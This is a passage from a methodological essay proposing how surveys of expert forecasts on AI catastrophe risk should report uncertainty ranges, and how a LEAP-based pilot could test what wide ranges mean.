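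Since nobody can check which combined range for a one-off catastrophe has the right width, a survey should publish the individual ranges and a summary that doesn't depend on how they are combined. It could count the experts on each side of a threshold that matters for policy, such as 10%. A's and C's ranges are entirely below 10%, E's is entirely at or above it, and B's and D's include figures on both sides. The point estimates alone would put three experts below 10% and two at or above it, which hides that two of the five would accept figures on either side. The summary could read: "The median answer was 5%. Two of five experts were sure that the chance was below 10%, one was sure that it was at least 10%, and two were unsure."

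If a survey asks about several steps toward a catastrophe, the analyst should keep each person's answers together. Murray and colleagues do this by drawing all the values for each simulation run from the same expert. This avoids the problem in Bates's calculation, where mixing optimists' and pessimists' answers lowered the average risk.

### A pilot

LEAP suits the questionnaire because its experts already answer questions every month. Researchers would randomly assign the experts to the four groups and show half of each group the correct answers to the three test cases before they forecast. Everyone would also answer a control question with known odds, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from a jar of 1,000 balls, 50 of them red.

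Six weeks later, everyone would answer the point questions again without seeing their first answers. In between, a random half would be paid to spend four hours reading arguments for high and low estimates. Comparing the halves would separate the effect of the reading from the effect of news, which reaches both. Some experts will drop out. Among LEAP's experts, completions fell by 23% between the first and second waves but by 4% between the second and third, so a pilot should recruit people who have already stayed for several waves.

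*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a simpler repeat at Harvard University, where audience members estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after an event by choosing from bins. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% bin, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question. The high figure is not surprising, because the audience had chosen to attend. The bins are a bigger problem for measuring resilience, because someone who moved from 41% to 59% would appear not to have moved, so a pilot should collect exact numbers.

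The main purpose of the repeat is to find out what a wide range means:

| Test | If wide ranges come from doubt about the odds | If they come only from vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the answers to the test cases first | Ranges stay about as wide | Ranges become narrower |
| Reading for four hours | Experts with wide ranges revise their points more than others | Experts with wide and narrow ranges revise about equally |

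Experts with higher point estimates have more room to revise them and usually give wider ranges, which alone could create a correlation between width and revision. The analysis should therefore compare experts whose first answers were similar. With about 85 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between width and revision. If 23% of them drop out, the smallest correlation it could detect as reliably rises to about 0.34.

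Murray and colleagues used a different test of whether widths make sense. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of a range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average, reasoning that experts far from their peers should be less sure. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Later revisions are better evidence of doubt, because an expert may have good reasons for disagreeing with the group. Estimates of large quantities also tend to have both wide ranges and large gaps between experts, which may explain part of the correlation.

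The pilot also needs questions that resolve soon, because Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. One question could repeat LEAP's about the record for software tasks in METR's tests, but for the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked when the record will reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Ten such questions, with three for each expert, would add little time. Half should be about something other than AI's abilities, such as investment or regulation, so that one surprise doesn't decide most of them. If the experts' ranges for these questions are too narrow, that would be a reason to combine their other ranges with one of the methods that give wider results.

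*Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, by Lyon, Fidler and Burgman, found that people were less overconfident when they rated their confidence in someone else's range than in their own. The second round could easily test this by showing each expert an anonymous colleague's range for a short-term question and asking how likely that range is to contain the result.

If wide ranges predict larger revisions among experts who understood the test cases, regular surveys should add the probe, which takes about 90 seconds per question. If only the resilience question predicts revisions, it could replace the range. If neither does, the wide ranges probably come from wording or habit, and a survey would lose little by asking only for a single probability.
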